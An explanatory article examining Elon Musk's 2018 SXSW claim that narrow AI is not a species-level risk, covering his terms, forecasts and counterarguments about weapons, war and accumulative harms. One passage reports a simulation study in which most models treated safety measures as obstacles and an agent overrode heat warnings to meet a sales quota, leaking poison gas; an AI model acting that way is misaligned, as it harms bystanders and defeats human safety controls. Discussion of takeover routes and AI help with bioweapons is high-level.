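# Elon Musk's 2018 remark that "narrow AI is not a species-level risk"

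## What Musk said at SXSW in March 2018

On 11 March 2018 Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, took audience questions at South by Southwest (SXSW), a yearly festival of technology, film and music in Austin, Texas. When the questions turned to artificial intelligence, Musk called it "far more dangerous than nukes", and most headlines used that line. In Syrmopoulos's version, printed in *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*, Musk also said that "narrow AI is not a species-level risk" but that digital superintelligence is. Narrow AI is a system that does one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing the board game Go or driving a car. Digital superintelligence is Musk's term for AI that far exceeds humans in all or nearly all kinds of problem solving. By a species-level risk he meant a danger to humanity as a whole, rather than to some people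 or institutions.

### The session

SXSW added the event, "Elon Musk Answers Your Questions!", at the last minute. Preliasco (2018), in *Our Last Innovation?*, an article on the festival's site, called it a surprise panel. The Irish Times (2018) got its invitation by email late on Saturday night, and Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* put the notice at 12 hours. The day before the event, Musk had appeared at a panel on the HBO series *Westworld* to show a short film that the show's creators, Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy, had made about SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket.

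Musk spoke at the Moody Theater, which seats 2,750 according to MedCity News' *Elon Musk*. Engadget's reporter guessed that about a thousand people attended, many of them press. Nolan moderated. The session started about half an hour late and ran for 80 minutes, and it was Musk's first official appearance at the festival since 2013, according to The AU Review's *Why Elon Musk really wants to go to Mars*.

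Accounts of the format differ slightly. Engadget described an online form that let anyone in the theater submit a question and vote on other people's, while The Irish Times reported that the audience sent live tweets to Nolan. Engadget's description is more detailed, and its reporter thought that the voting, in a room full of Musk's admirers, produced a lot of soft questions. The first was how people could help with Mars. Nobody was likely to press Musk for definitions in that setting.

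Musk had several stakes in AI at the time. He had co-founded OpenAI, then a non-profit research group, in 2015 and had just left its board, according to IBTimes India to avoid a conflict of interest. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, later attributed his departure from OpenAI to a power struggle with Sam Altman over its control and direction. Tesla's self-driving cars depended on machine learning, as Fortune (2017) pointed out when it questioned how frightened Musk really was. He also had a neuroscience company, Neuralink, with "the mission of building a hard drive for your brain", according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. Musk was therefore selling one kind of narrow AI when he ranked narrow AI low among the dangers, which is a reason to check his ranking but not to think it wrong. He had drawn the same line about two weeks earlier in a tweet against the psychologist Steven Pinker,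 reported in Morris (2018), *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker*.

### The answer on AI, step by step

The question came from the audience. MedCity News reported that it was about how Musk's well-known worry differed from the views of other experts. Gonzalez, in *Elon Musk Stresses Out Over the Telsa Model 3 and A.I*, reported it more bluntly, as a question about why the experts don't share the worry.

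Musk began by criticizing AI experts, who he said "think they know more than they do", according to MedCity News. He argued that they define themselves by their intelligence, so they dislike the idea of a machine cleverer than they are and dismiss it. This argument is weak because it guesses at motives, and a vain expert can still be right about the technology. His argument from the experts' forecasting record was stronger. "Their batting average is quite weak," he said, according to IBTimes India, and his example was Go.

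Musk described the progress of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory. He said that in six to nine months it went from being unable to beat a reasonably good player to beating the European champion, then the long-time world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, then the reigning champion, and then everyone at once in simultaneous games. After that came AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and could learn more or less any game from its rules. In *Elon Musk transcript* (2018), an edited transcript published by the Australian investment firm Spaceship, Musk says that AlphaZero crushed AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

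Some of Musk's details were imprecise. MedCity News dated an early AlphaGo victory to January 2016 and the defeat of Ke Jie, the top player, to May 2017, a gap of sixteen months, not nine. Gonzalez correctly credited the 100–0 score to a different program, AlphaGo Zero. These errors do little to weaken Musk's point, because experts had expected computers to need at least another decade to beat the best Go players, as MedCity News recalled.

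Musk took his next example from his own business. He predicted that by the end of 2019 self-driving would cover "essentially all modes of driving" and be 100 to 200 percent safer than a human driver. That did not happen by then. Musk had conceded earlier in the session that people find his timelines optimistic, but the missed prediction is still awkward given his complaint about other people's prediction records.

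AlphaGo, AlphaZero and a self-driving car are all narrow AI. Musk therefore took his evidence for the speed of progress from the kind of system he considered no threat to the species, and used it to warn about a kind that nobody had built. He does not explain in the quoted remarks how one leads to the other. Preliasco, summarizing the talk, explained that if the same learning methods were applied to general problem solving instead of a single game, a system that far surpassed people at it could then improve itself. Musk and the experts he was criticizing mainly disagreed about whether the methods carry over in this way, and rapid progress at Go does not settle that question.

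Musk moved directly from the rate of improvement to superintelligence. He said people have to find a way to make its arrival "symbiotic with humanity", and called this "the single biggest existential crisis that we face and the most pressing one".

Musk proposed a regulator, though he said he normally prefers less regulation. He argued that AI was a serious danger to the public, so a public body should have "insight and then oversight" to confirm that everyone develops it safely. Preliasco and MedCity News both give the phrase in that form, while Engadget and Spaceship printed "insight and oversight". The "then" matters a little because Musk had described two stages in 2017. In remarks that Fortune (2017) reproduced, he said government should first have enough insight to understand what is going on, and should then decide which rules are appropriate. He added that he was not advocating a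 stop to AI development. He had made a similar case to American state governors in July 2017, when he called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", as Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*. According to the printed accounts, he did not say at SXSW who would run the body, what powers it would have, or whether it would deal with narrow AI.

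Musk used the nuclear comparison to support this demand. He argued that nobody would suggest letting anyone who wants to build nuclear warheads do so, and that AI is the greater danger, so leaving it without a regulator is "insane". He gave no probabilities or death tolls.

According to Preliasco, Musk also described a possible good outcome, in which people achieve a symbiosis with a benign AI, perhaps through a direct link between brain and computer. He remarked that people are already cyborgs in a sense, since phones and computers are extensions of them. Choosing the AI's goal would be hard. In his example, reported by PJ Media, a superintelligent system with the goal of maximizing human happiness might round everybody up and inject their brains with dopamine and serotonin. Musk preferred that it maximize "the freedom of action of humanity". Gonzalez quoted him as saying that if humanity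 does decide to build superintelligence, "we need to do it carefully".

### The wording of the narrow-AI passage

Syrmopoulos's article, which Eurasia Review republished from the site Truth in Media, has the fullest printed text of the remark. After the sentence about species-level risk, Musk continued: "It will result in dislocation… lost jobs… better weaponry and that sort of thing." He then repeated that narrow AI is not a "fundamental, species-level risk" and ended, "but digital super-intelligence is".

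Syrmopoulos did not indicate whether the two ellipses mark pauses or cuts. Pauses are fairly likely, because Engadget's reporter saw Musk often lose his way, stop for long moments and change topic mid-sentence, though the pauses grew shorter when he got to AI. Cutting a few words inside the list would not change its meaning much, but cutting a whole qualifying clause would, and the printed text does not rule that out.

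Two other accounts support the substance of the remark. Engadget paraphrased Musk as saying that current, narrow uses of AI threaten no more than "a few jobs", whereas an all-purpose superintelligence would threaten civilization itself. This is milder than Syrmopoulos's text because it omits weapons and mentions only a few jobs instead of "dislocation". Torque News' *Elon Musk Warns of AI for the Future* (2021) is closer to Syrmopoulos's text. Its writer, a Tesla investor, summarized a video in which Musk denied that narrow AI is a species-level risk and listed dislocation, lost jobs and improved weapons, in that order. He dated the video to 2019 and did not mention SXSW, but the video also contains the comparison with warheads, and the close match means it is very probably the same talk. His summary gives Tesla's self-driving software as an example of narrow AI. Neither Syrmopoulos nor Engadget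 includes that example in the passage, so it may well be the writer's own.

Direct quotations in the coverage of this session are not always reliable. The Irish Times quoted Musk as saying that people are in general smarter than we think they are, which is the opposite of his point. Judging by Spaceship's garbled transcript, Musk seems to have started the sentence the wrong way round and then corrected himself, which may explain the misquotation. Lepitak (2018), in *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads*, quoted him as asking why there is no "regulatory insight", where other reporters heard "oversight".

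Reports also differ on how Musk compared AI with nuclear weapons, which he did at least twice, once with warheads and once with "nukes". For "nukes", Spaceship, Engadget, MedCity News, IBTimes India and Syrmopoulos have "far more dangerous than nukes", as does Environment + Energy Leader's *Musk*, which adds "by far" at the end. Futurism's *3 Takeaways from Elon Musk’s SXSW Talk (and One Song)* (2018) and PJ Media have "much more dangerous". For warheads, Spaceship, Engadget, IBTimes India and Rawlins's *Musk says interplanetary colonisation vital* (2018) describe the danger of AI as "much greater". Syrmopoulos has "much bigger", as does Business Recorder's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is more dangerous than nuclear wars*, which credited Business Insider. "Far more" and "much greater" appear in more of these reports, but the differences don't affect the meaning.

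### Where in the answer it came

The position of the narrow-AI sentence matters more than these variants, and the reports conflict on it. Syrmopoulos and Engadget placed it before the nuclear comparison. The Torque News summary puts the comparison first, then narrow AI, and finally the advice to build superintelligence very carefully.

Syrmopoulos evidently arranged the quotations to suit his article, so their order is poor evidence. He put the attack on the experts and the AlphaGo story after the nuclear lines, although the question was about the experts and both Spaceship and MedCity News have Musk starting with them. That leaves Engadget, which otherwise follows the course of the answer fairly well but paraphrases the passage in a sentence about the growth of computer intelligence. A reporter could easily have moved it there.

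Spaceship's transcript gives some indirect support to the later position. It covers the experts, AlphaGo, self-driving, the public body and the warheads in that order, without the narrow-AI passage. After "nukes" it jumps to the chance of another dark age, with no question from Nolan in between. Something is missing there, and the narrow-AI passage would fit. Gonzalez's report also ends its account of the AI answer with the advice to be careful, and Torque News puts that advice in the same place. None of this is conclusive, because Spaceship's transcript leaves out material elsewhere too.

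The printed reports don't settle whether Musk made the remark about narrow AI before or after he compared AI with nuclear weapons, though after is somewhat more likely. SXSW filmed the session, and Futurism's report included the video, so the recording could settle the order. If the remark came after, Musk made the comparison without any qualification, and a reporter who stopped taking notes at that point would have missed his explanation of which AI he meant.

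## What Musk meant by narrow AI and digital superintelligence

Judging by the printed accounts, Musk did not define his terms at SXSW. Writers on AI mostly agree about what narrow AI is but disagree about nearly everything concerning more advanced kinds of AI, so what he meant by "narrow AI" is clearer than what he meant by "digital superintelligence".

### The terms

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that developers have to retrain a narrow system for each new task, and that its scope is predictable even when its results are not. Nobody can foresee a strong chess program's moves, for example, but it will only ever play chess. "Narrow" describes the range of tasks a system can do, so a narrow system can still be far better than any human at its own task.

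In Aguirre's scheme, general-purpose AI handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody explicitly trained it for. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, are the usual example. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. Many writers use the term for AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for AI that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level without supervision, which no single person can do.

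Most writers on superintelligence start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) paraphrases his definition as an intellect that far surpasses people in every field of practical importance, from scientific creativity to social skills and wisdom. Musk's "digital" means only that the intellect runs on computers.

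These writers don't all use the same standard for superintelligence. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, in their own definition, compare it with the best human brains, while Aguirre requires it to outperform the collective expertise of humanity. Aguirre's standard is much higher, because a system could outthink every individual physicist and still fall short of the whole profession. Musk has used both standards in his forecasts.

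"Species-level risk" is Musk's phrase. The nearest scholarly term is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count even if everyone survived it, but a war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if humanity recovered.

Musk probably used "species-level risk" to mean something close to existential risk. He counted better weapons among the lesser risks, and they can kill a great many people, so his threshold must be well above mass death. In the same answer he called superintelligence an "existential crisis". But Engadget paraphrased him as describing a threat to civilization, which could collapse while people survived and rebuilt. Under that looser reading, it is harder to conclude that narrow AI falls below the threshold, since a system might be able to cause a collapse but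 not extinction.

### The exchange with Steven Pinker

Musk had used the distinction before SXSW, in an argument about his own cars. In February 2018, Pinker appeared on the podcast *Geek's Guide to the Galaxy*. *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker* (Schilling, 2018) reports that Pinker compared the fear of AI with the dire predictions about the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates. He also called Musk "the world's most energetic purveyor" of the technology Musk warned about. If Musk were serious about the threat, Pinker said, "he'd stop building those self-driving cars". Morris reported that Pinker also said Musk does not worry about his cars deciding to mow people down on sidewalks.

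Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February, dismayed that "even Pinker" did not understand the difference between "functional/narrow AI (eg. car)" and general AI. He wrote that general AI "literally" has "a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function".

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent with such a function calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability under that action and adding up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. For a Go program, the function can be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, in which case nothing off the board affects the score and the program has nothing more to gain after a win.

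Musk did not explain "open-ended". Schilling, a management professor, took him to mean that narrow programs cannot change the objective their makers gave them. Musk could also have meant a goal for which the score can always go higher and anything in the world might help to raise it. His example at SXSW, a system that maximizes human happiness by drugging everybody, fits this second reading better, because the system's goal never changes and it pursues that goal much further than anyone wanted.

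The claim about computing power is weaker. Nobody had built general AI in 2018, so it had no computing power, and more computing power does not by itself make a system general.

The tweet is a good reply to the picture of murderous cars, and Morris called Pinker's remark "deeply silly". It is a weaker reply to the charge of inconsistency, because work on narrow AI may bring general AI closer. Morris conceded that developing Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, might contribute something to general AI. Musk was consistent if that contribution is small, but if good driving needs much of what general intelligence needs, a company that solves driving has taken a large step toward what Musk fears.

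### The 2023 Senate meeting

Musk made nearly the same distinction five years later, when more than 20 leaders from technology companies and civil society met privately with US senators on 13 September 2023. Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, reported that, according to one unnamed person in the room, Musk told the senators not to worry about self-driving cars and to concentrate on what he called deeper AI. He was particularly concerned about data centers big enough to be visible from space, with a level of intelligence hard to comprehend today. He also said he had raised the risks of "deep AI and super intelligence" with senior officials in China.

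Edgerton took "deep AI" as an apparent reference to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. That reading is probably wrong, because self-driving cars also use deep learning, so the term would not distinguish deep AI from the AI in those cars. The account comes from one anonymous attendee, which makes it weak evidence, but it closely matches the tweet.

Musk's description of the AI he did not consider a species-level risk hardly changed over these years, and cars were his usual example. He called the dangerous kind general AI in the tweet, digital superintelligence at SXSW, and deeper AI in the Senate. An AI that only equaled people would be general but not superintelligent, and it is unclear from these statements whether Musk would call that a species-level risk. He may not have thought the difference mattered if he expected AI to pass quickly from human-level to superintelligent.

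### Three test cases

AlphaZero fits the narrow category well. It plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) far better than any human and does nothing else, and DeepMind had to train it separately for each game. MuZero, a successor that learned games without DeepMind giving it the rules, is a borderline case. Aguirre lists it as general-purpose AI, but that seems generous by his own definition, since MuZero also needed fresh training for every game.

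A self-driving car is a less clear example of narrow AI. Driving is one task, but it happens among pedestrians and roadworks instead of on a game board, and the car acts without waiting for anyone's approval. Aguirre treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties, and thinks the greatest danger comes from systems with high levels of all three. A driverless car has a lot of autonomy and very little generality. It can kill people, but it cannot take up another activity that might do more harm.

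The general-purpose models and agents of 2026 fit neither of Musk's categories. An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, rather than only answering as a simpler chatbot does. For example, the *Terms of Service* (2026) of Musk's company SpaceXSI say that some features let its chatbot, Grok, browse the web, run code, modify files, send communications and deal with financial institutions on users' behalf.

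Some writers still call such systems narrow. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane do, although they also define narrow AI as lacking versatility, which hardly fits a program that can both write software and handle somebody's bank account. Aguirre explains that the label comes from how developers train a language model, which is to do one thing, predict words. He responds that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the training produces a surprisingly general system. His argument is more convincing. But the models are not superintelligent either, because they are not superior to people in nearly every domain. They outdo leading specialists at some tasks but still make things up, as SpaceXSI itself cautions about Grok.

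In 2018 this gap in Musk's scheme mattered little, and Engadget's reporter could treat "current" and "narrow" as more or less the same thing. The gap is serious now. The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* described a University of Maryland project that put AI models through thousands of simulated decisions. Under increasing pressure, most of the models treated safety measures as obstacles. In one scenario, an agent in charge of a chemical plant overrides heat warnings to meet a sales quota and leaks poisonous gas into the neighborhood. A simulated gas leak is nowhere near a species-level risk, but a sales quota is enough to make the agent cause it, without superintelligence or an open-ended goal of its own.

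### From Go to superintelligence

At SXSW Musk argued from the speed of progress in narrow systems, and several further premises are needed to get from there to superintelligence.

One is that methods that succeed where the score is clear will also succeed where it isn't. AlphaZero could play itself millions of times because the rules of Go fit into a short program and a computer can determine who won. Nobody can write down the rules of diplomacy or rehearse a war a million times, and people disagree about what counts as winning. Aguirre thinks developers could probably train a narrow system to beat people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task by constructing a score for it. Even if he is right, much of what people do is not a discrete, well-defined task. The separate skills would also have to be combined in one system, since a thousand programs, each superhuman at one task, would not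 amount to a general intelligence.

Progress would then have to continue well past the human level. AlphaZero is evidence for Musk's view here, because it overtook human play without studying human games. Many writers expect AI to make the remaining progress by improving itself. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane objected in 2025 that nobody had yet observed a system improving itself autonomously. That same year, Aguirre pointed to a weaker form of self-improvement already under way, in which AI helps human researchers build the next AI.

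AI mostly became general in a different way from the one Musk described. As Aguirre recounts, developers trained models to predict text from enormous datasets and then refined them with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Musk's examples were still relevant, because AlphaZero also learned through reinforcement learning.

### How far off superintelligence is

Adam Cheyer, a co-founder of Siri, spoke at the same festival the day before Musk's session. He was responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029. "I would put it at 100 years," he said, according to Xconomy's *A.I. Is Advanced, But Decades From Singularity and Elon Musk’s Fears*, and he thought AI had done nothing close to what a two-year-old can do. Superintelligence would presumably take even longer. His estimate was unusually long even then. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane report that in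 a survey Bostrom cited in 2014, the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. Cheyer also admitted that he had never expected to see Boston Dynamics' robots or the IBM computer that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy* in his lifetime. He had therefore underestimated AI before, which is roughly what Musk was complaining about.

Musk's distinction offers little comfort on his own timetable. It is reassuring on Cheyer's, under which existing AI threatens jobs and AI that threatens the species is a problem for the next century.

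In April 2024, Musk expected language models to surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025 (Chris Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). That October, he said AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two, and what all humans can do combined probably three years after that (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). In a June 2025 talk, he predicted digital superintelligence within about a year or two, if a machine-made summary by Summify is right. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, or by 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity collectively in five years (quoted in The Star).

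Musk's predicted dates have moved later. At Davos he was still waiting for what he had forecast for the end of 2025. Between October 2024 and January 2026, his date for AI that surpasses all humans combined moved from about 2028 or 2029 to about 2031. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, who list 2029 as his date for AGI, describe his predictions as consistent, which is too generous. There is reason to discount his dates, but even several more years of delay would leave them far short of Cheyer's century.

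In October 2024 Musk said AI was most likely going to be great, with perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance that it "goes bad". He did not say what "bad" covers, so the figure is not an estimate of extinction risk. His figure is not unusual. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite a survey of 2,778 researchers in which between 37.8 and 51.4 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to consequences as serious as human extinction.

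### Musk's own AI company

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and Aguirre counts it among the companies founded specifically to pursue AGI. SpaceX acquired it on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. On 4 October Musk announced that it would be renamed SpaceXSI, after President Trump pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company's terms of 27 October give its full name as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and describe its work as building AI "to accelerate human scientific discovery" and its mission as advancing "our collective understanding of the universe".

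The company's stated aims do not mention superintelligence, and its name is poor evidence that it has built it, because Trump uses the term to mean AI in general. If "super intelligence" covers even a Go program, people can no longer use the term as Musk did in 2018, to say which AI is dangerous.

SpaceX's prospectus is better evidence of what the company is doing. The company is developing Macrohard, a platform intended to create "a fully AI-operated software company", and it trains its models in a gigawatt-scale cluster of data centers in Tennessee and Mississippi. Musk had warned the senators about installations of this sort. The Star quotes his explanation that he fears the race to build such AI but would "rather be a participant than a bystander". Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk wants to be there to see the outcome even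 if it is bad.

Pinker's complaint was weak when applied to self-driving cars, but it is much stronger when applied to Grok, because Musk can no longer answer that he sells only narrow AI. This does not make his warning false, and a person can consistently compete to build something he would prefer nobody built.

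## Whether narrow AI could threaten the species

In the printed accounts of the SXSW session, Musk said that narrow AI is not a species-level risk but gave no argument for the claim. There is a fairly good argument for it. Setting it out in steps is useful because the usual objections apply to different steps.

### The argument in premises

1. An AI system could destroy humanity by its own actions only if it could act in many domains and overcome people's resistance.
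2. A narrow system cannot do this, because it does only one task or a few.
3. People can switch a narrow system off when it does harm.
4. The harm from narrow AI therefore goes no further than what people do with it.
5. People with narrow AI cannot wipe out the species or ruin its future for good.

Musk's claim follows from the last two statements. The final one is easy to leave out because having people in charge of a tool sounds reassuring, but it is reassuring only if there are limits to what they can do with it.

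The idea that a machine would need many abilities to threaten the species comes from the literature on superintelligence. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), a critique of Bostrom, lists the abilities that Bostrom thought would speed a machine's rise to dominance: raising its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A program with only one of these would face people who could use all the others against it. For example, a program that excelled only at hacking might black out a city, but it could not persuade repair crews to leave the power off.

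The ability to improve AI, which is on the list, complicates the premise about narrow systems. Improving AI is arguably a single kind of task, and a program that did nothing else might produce a successor that was no longer narrow. In Bostrom's model, dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort spent improving it and R is its resistance to improvement. If effort grows with intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall objected that resistance may grow too, as the easy improvements run out. If both grow linearly, the rate of improvement levels off and no explosion follows. Musk could fairly answer that in either case the danger would come from the successor, which is superintelligence by another route. But a regulator who cared only about superintelligence would then still have to watch some narrow systems.

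The technology investor Elad Gil defends a version of this argument in a blog post that separates technology-level threats from species-level ones. At the technology level, AI might manipulate an election, shut down a hospital or a power grid, or help design a virus that escapes from a laboratory and causes a pandemic. Gil thinks the species could survive all of these, since in the worst case people could shut down every data center and computer in the world and start again. He thinks a species-level threat needs AI that writes its own successors and evolves, or advanced robots, or both. Until AI has robots, it depends on living people to act in the physical world and would not outlast them.

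Gil's off switch is a good answer to the power grid case, but it would not stop the virus, which would keep spreading between people after the computer that helped design it was turned off. Somebody also has to want to use the switch, and a general who is winning a war with the help of an AI targeting system will not want to turn it off.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* makes the most direct objection: narrow expertise in a dangerous domain is enough for disaster. The article disputes the assumption that people can do only limited harm with narrow tools, but not the premise that a narrow system cannot defeat humanity by itself, because it accepts that loss of control over AI requires AGI. Its main example is a malicious expert who has a model with powerful biological capabilities. Because AI progress has been uneven, the article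 predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

The best-known demonstration used MegaSyn, a certainly narrow system that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, used to look for new drugs. For a talk at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues had the software look for poisons instead. It produced 40,000 candidate substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The candidates included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some predicted to be more toxic than an established nerve agent. The team published the result as a warning in 2022 and did not make or test any of the substances.

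The experiment therefore showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but it did not establish whether the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, draws this distinction clearly. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, described the result as a wake-up call but pointed out that traditional chemical weapons remain easier to make than new ones. Their caution deserves some weight because one of them also co-wrote the Urbina paper.

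Chemical weapons are poorly suited to causing extinction. A poison harms only the people it reaches, so killing more people requires more poison and more ways to deliver it, however many toxic molecules the attacker can choose from. A contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker, so biological weapons are a stronger challenge to Musk's claim.

Many specialized biological tools are already in circulation. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the expert report of that name, states that 23 percent of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 percent of those are fully open-source. Only 3 percent of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards. These figures describe what the tools might contribute to, not actual harm. They weaken the premise that narrow systems can be switched off, because nobody can recall an open-source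 program once people have copied it.

Whether help from AI gets anyone closer to a working weapon is a separate question. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of it in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, without the chatbots' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with chatbots (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) finished the core tasks.

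The chatbots seem to have helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the internet group completed the step. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial had less statistical power than planned. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

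Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already disputed the idea that a lack of hands-on know-how protects the public. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. Building a bomb differs from making a virus, but the case exposes a limit of the trial. Hong and colleagues recruited volunteers and paid them by the hour, and the average result for such people is a poor guide to what a rare, determined person could do.

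The trial bears on narrow AI only indirectly, because chatbots are general-purpose models. They can help a novice by explaining procedures and answering questions in plain language, which a drug-design program does not do. The finding that laboratory work stops most beginners still applies, since a design program leaves that work to its user. But this finding is not reassuring about trained biologists with specialized tools, the people in Transformer's example. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models made for biology make fewer errors.

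### Better weaponry and another world war

Musk himself gave a reason to doubt his claim. He named better weaponry among the effects of narrow AI, and Wall's *Mars Colony Would Be a Hedge Against World War III* (2018) reported that in the same session he said it was unlikely that "we'll never have another world war again". He thought such a war could bring on a dark age. Syrmopoulos and Spaceship both quoted him as calling another dark age "likely". In Spaceship's fuller text, he added that he was not predicting that one was about to begin, only that there was "some probability" of it. He wanted bases on the Moon and Mars before another world war, so that people there could help bring civilization back.

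Narrow AI could contribute to the fall of civilization if it improves weapons and those weapons make the next world war worse. Whether that makes it a species-level risk depends on whether humanity would survive the war.

In the mildest case, AI makes a conventional war deadlier by finding targets faster and steering drones. Tens of millions of people might die, but humanity would survive, as it did both world wars, so this case is consistent with Musk's remark.

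AI could also help start a nuclear war. Deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to strike back. A narrow program that was very good at locating submarines could destroy that confidence and give a frightened government a reason to fire first. Billions might die in the war and the famine after it. Even so, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would not be easy. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer and his colleagues considered nuclear war an unlikely route to extinction and pandemics a bigger threat. If the survivors rebuilt after some centuries, the war would have caused the kind of dark age Musk described, but scholars would call it an existential catastrophe if people survived and could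 never rebuild.

A war might instead leave most people alive under a single government. Dictators have always needed soldiers, informers and officials, any of whom may change sides. As narrow AI does more of these people's work, a dictator has to keep fewer of them loyal. If such a regime could last forever, it too would count as an existential catastrophe, although Musk probably did not have this in mind when he said "species-level risk".

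Musk seems not to have counted a dark age as a species-level risk. He spoke of shortening it, so he expected it to end. But he also wanted a "seed of human civilization somewhere else", which suggests he was not sure the Earth would recover without help.

Governments can fight a ruinous war without AI, so the relevant risk is how much AI adds to the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a world war this century is 50 percent and that 1 in 100 such wars would permanently damage humanity's prospects. The risk of permanent damage is then 0.5 percent. If AI weapons doubled the share of wars that do such damage, the risk would rise to 1 percent, and AI would account for half of it even if each program did only the one task it was built for.

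Musk could reply that this is a risk of war, to be addressed through diplomacy and arms control. He did say that narrow AI is not a "fundamental" species-level risk, and he may have meant that it worsens existing dangers without creating a new one. If so, the objection doesn't refute his remark, but the remark is less reassuring than it seems, because a worsened danger can kill as many people as a new one.

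### Many smaller harms

A threat to the species may not require a single disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh mainly contrasts accumulative risk with the usual fears about AGI and superintelligence, but adds in a footnote that the argument also holds for narrower systems with extreme capabilities in particular domains.

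Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, surveillance has worn away trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

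This is a serious problem for the idea of an off switch. None of the systems in the story is an existential threat by itself, and each is useful to somebody, so nobody would know which one to turn off or when.

The story is less convincing as an account of human extinction. Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the Covid pandemic showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards, and the world economy did recover from Covid. The scenario also relies on AI agents and personal assistants that do many kinds of work, so it is weak evidence about narrow AI.

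Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay by an ethicist at UMass Boston, also starts from everyday effects. People who leave decisions about hiring, loans and entertainment to algorithms gradually get worse at making them. Recommendation systems reduce chance discoveries, and students who let a chatbot write their essays lose practice in critical thinking. The essay reaches the milder conclusion that the species will survive but people's lives will be poorer.

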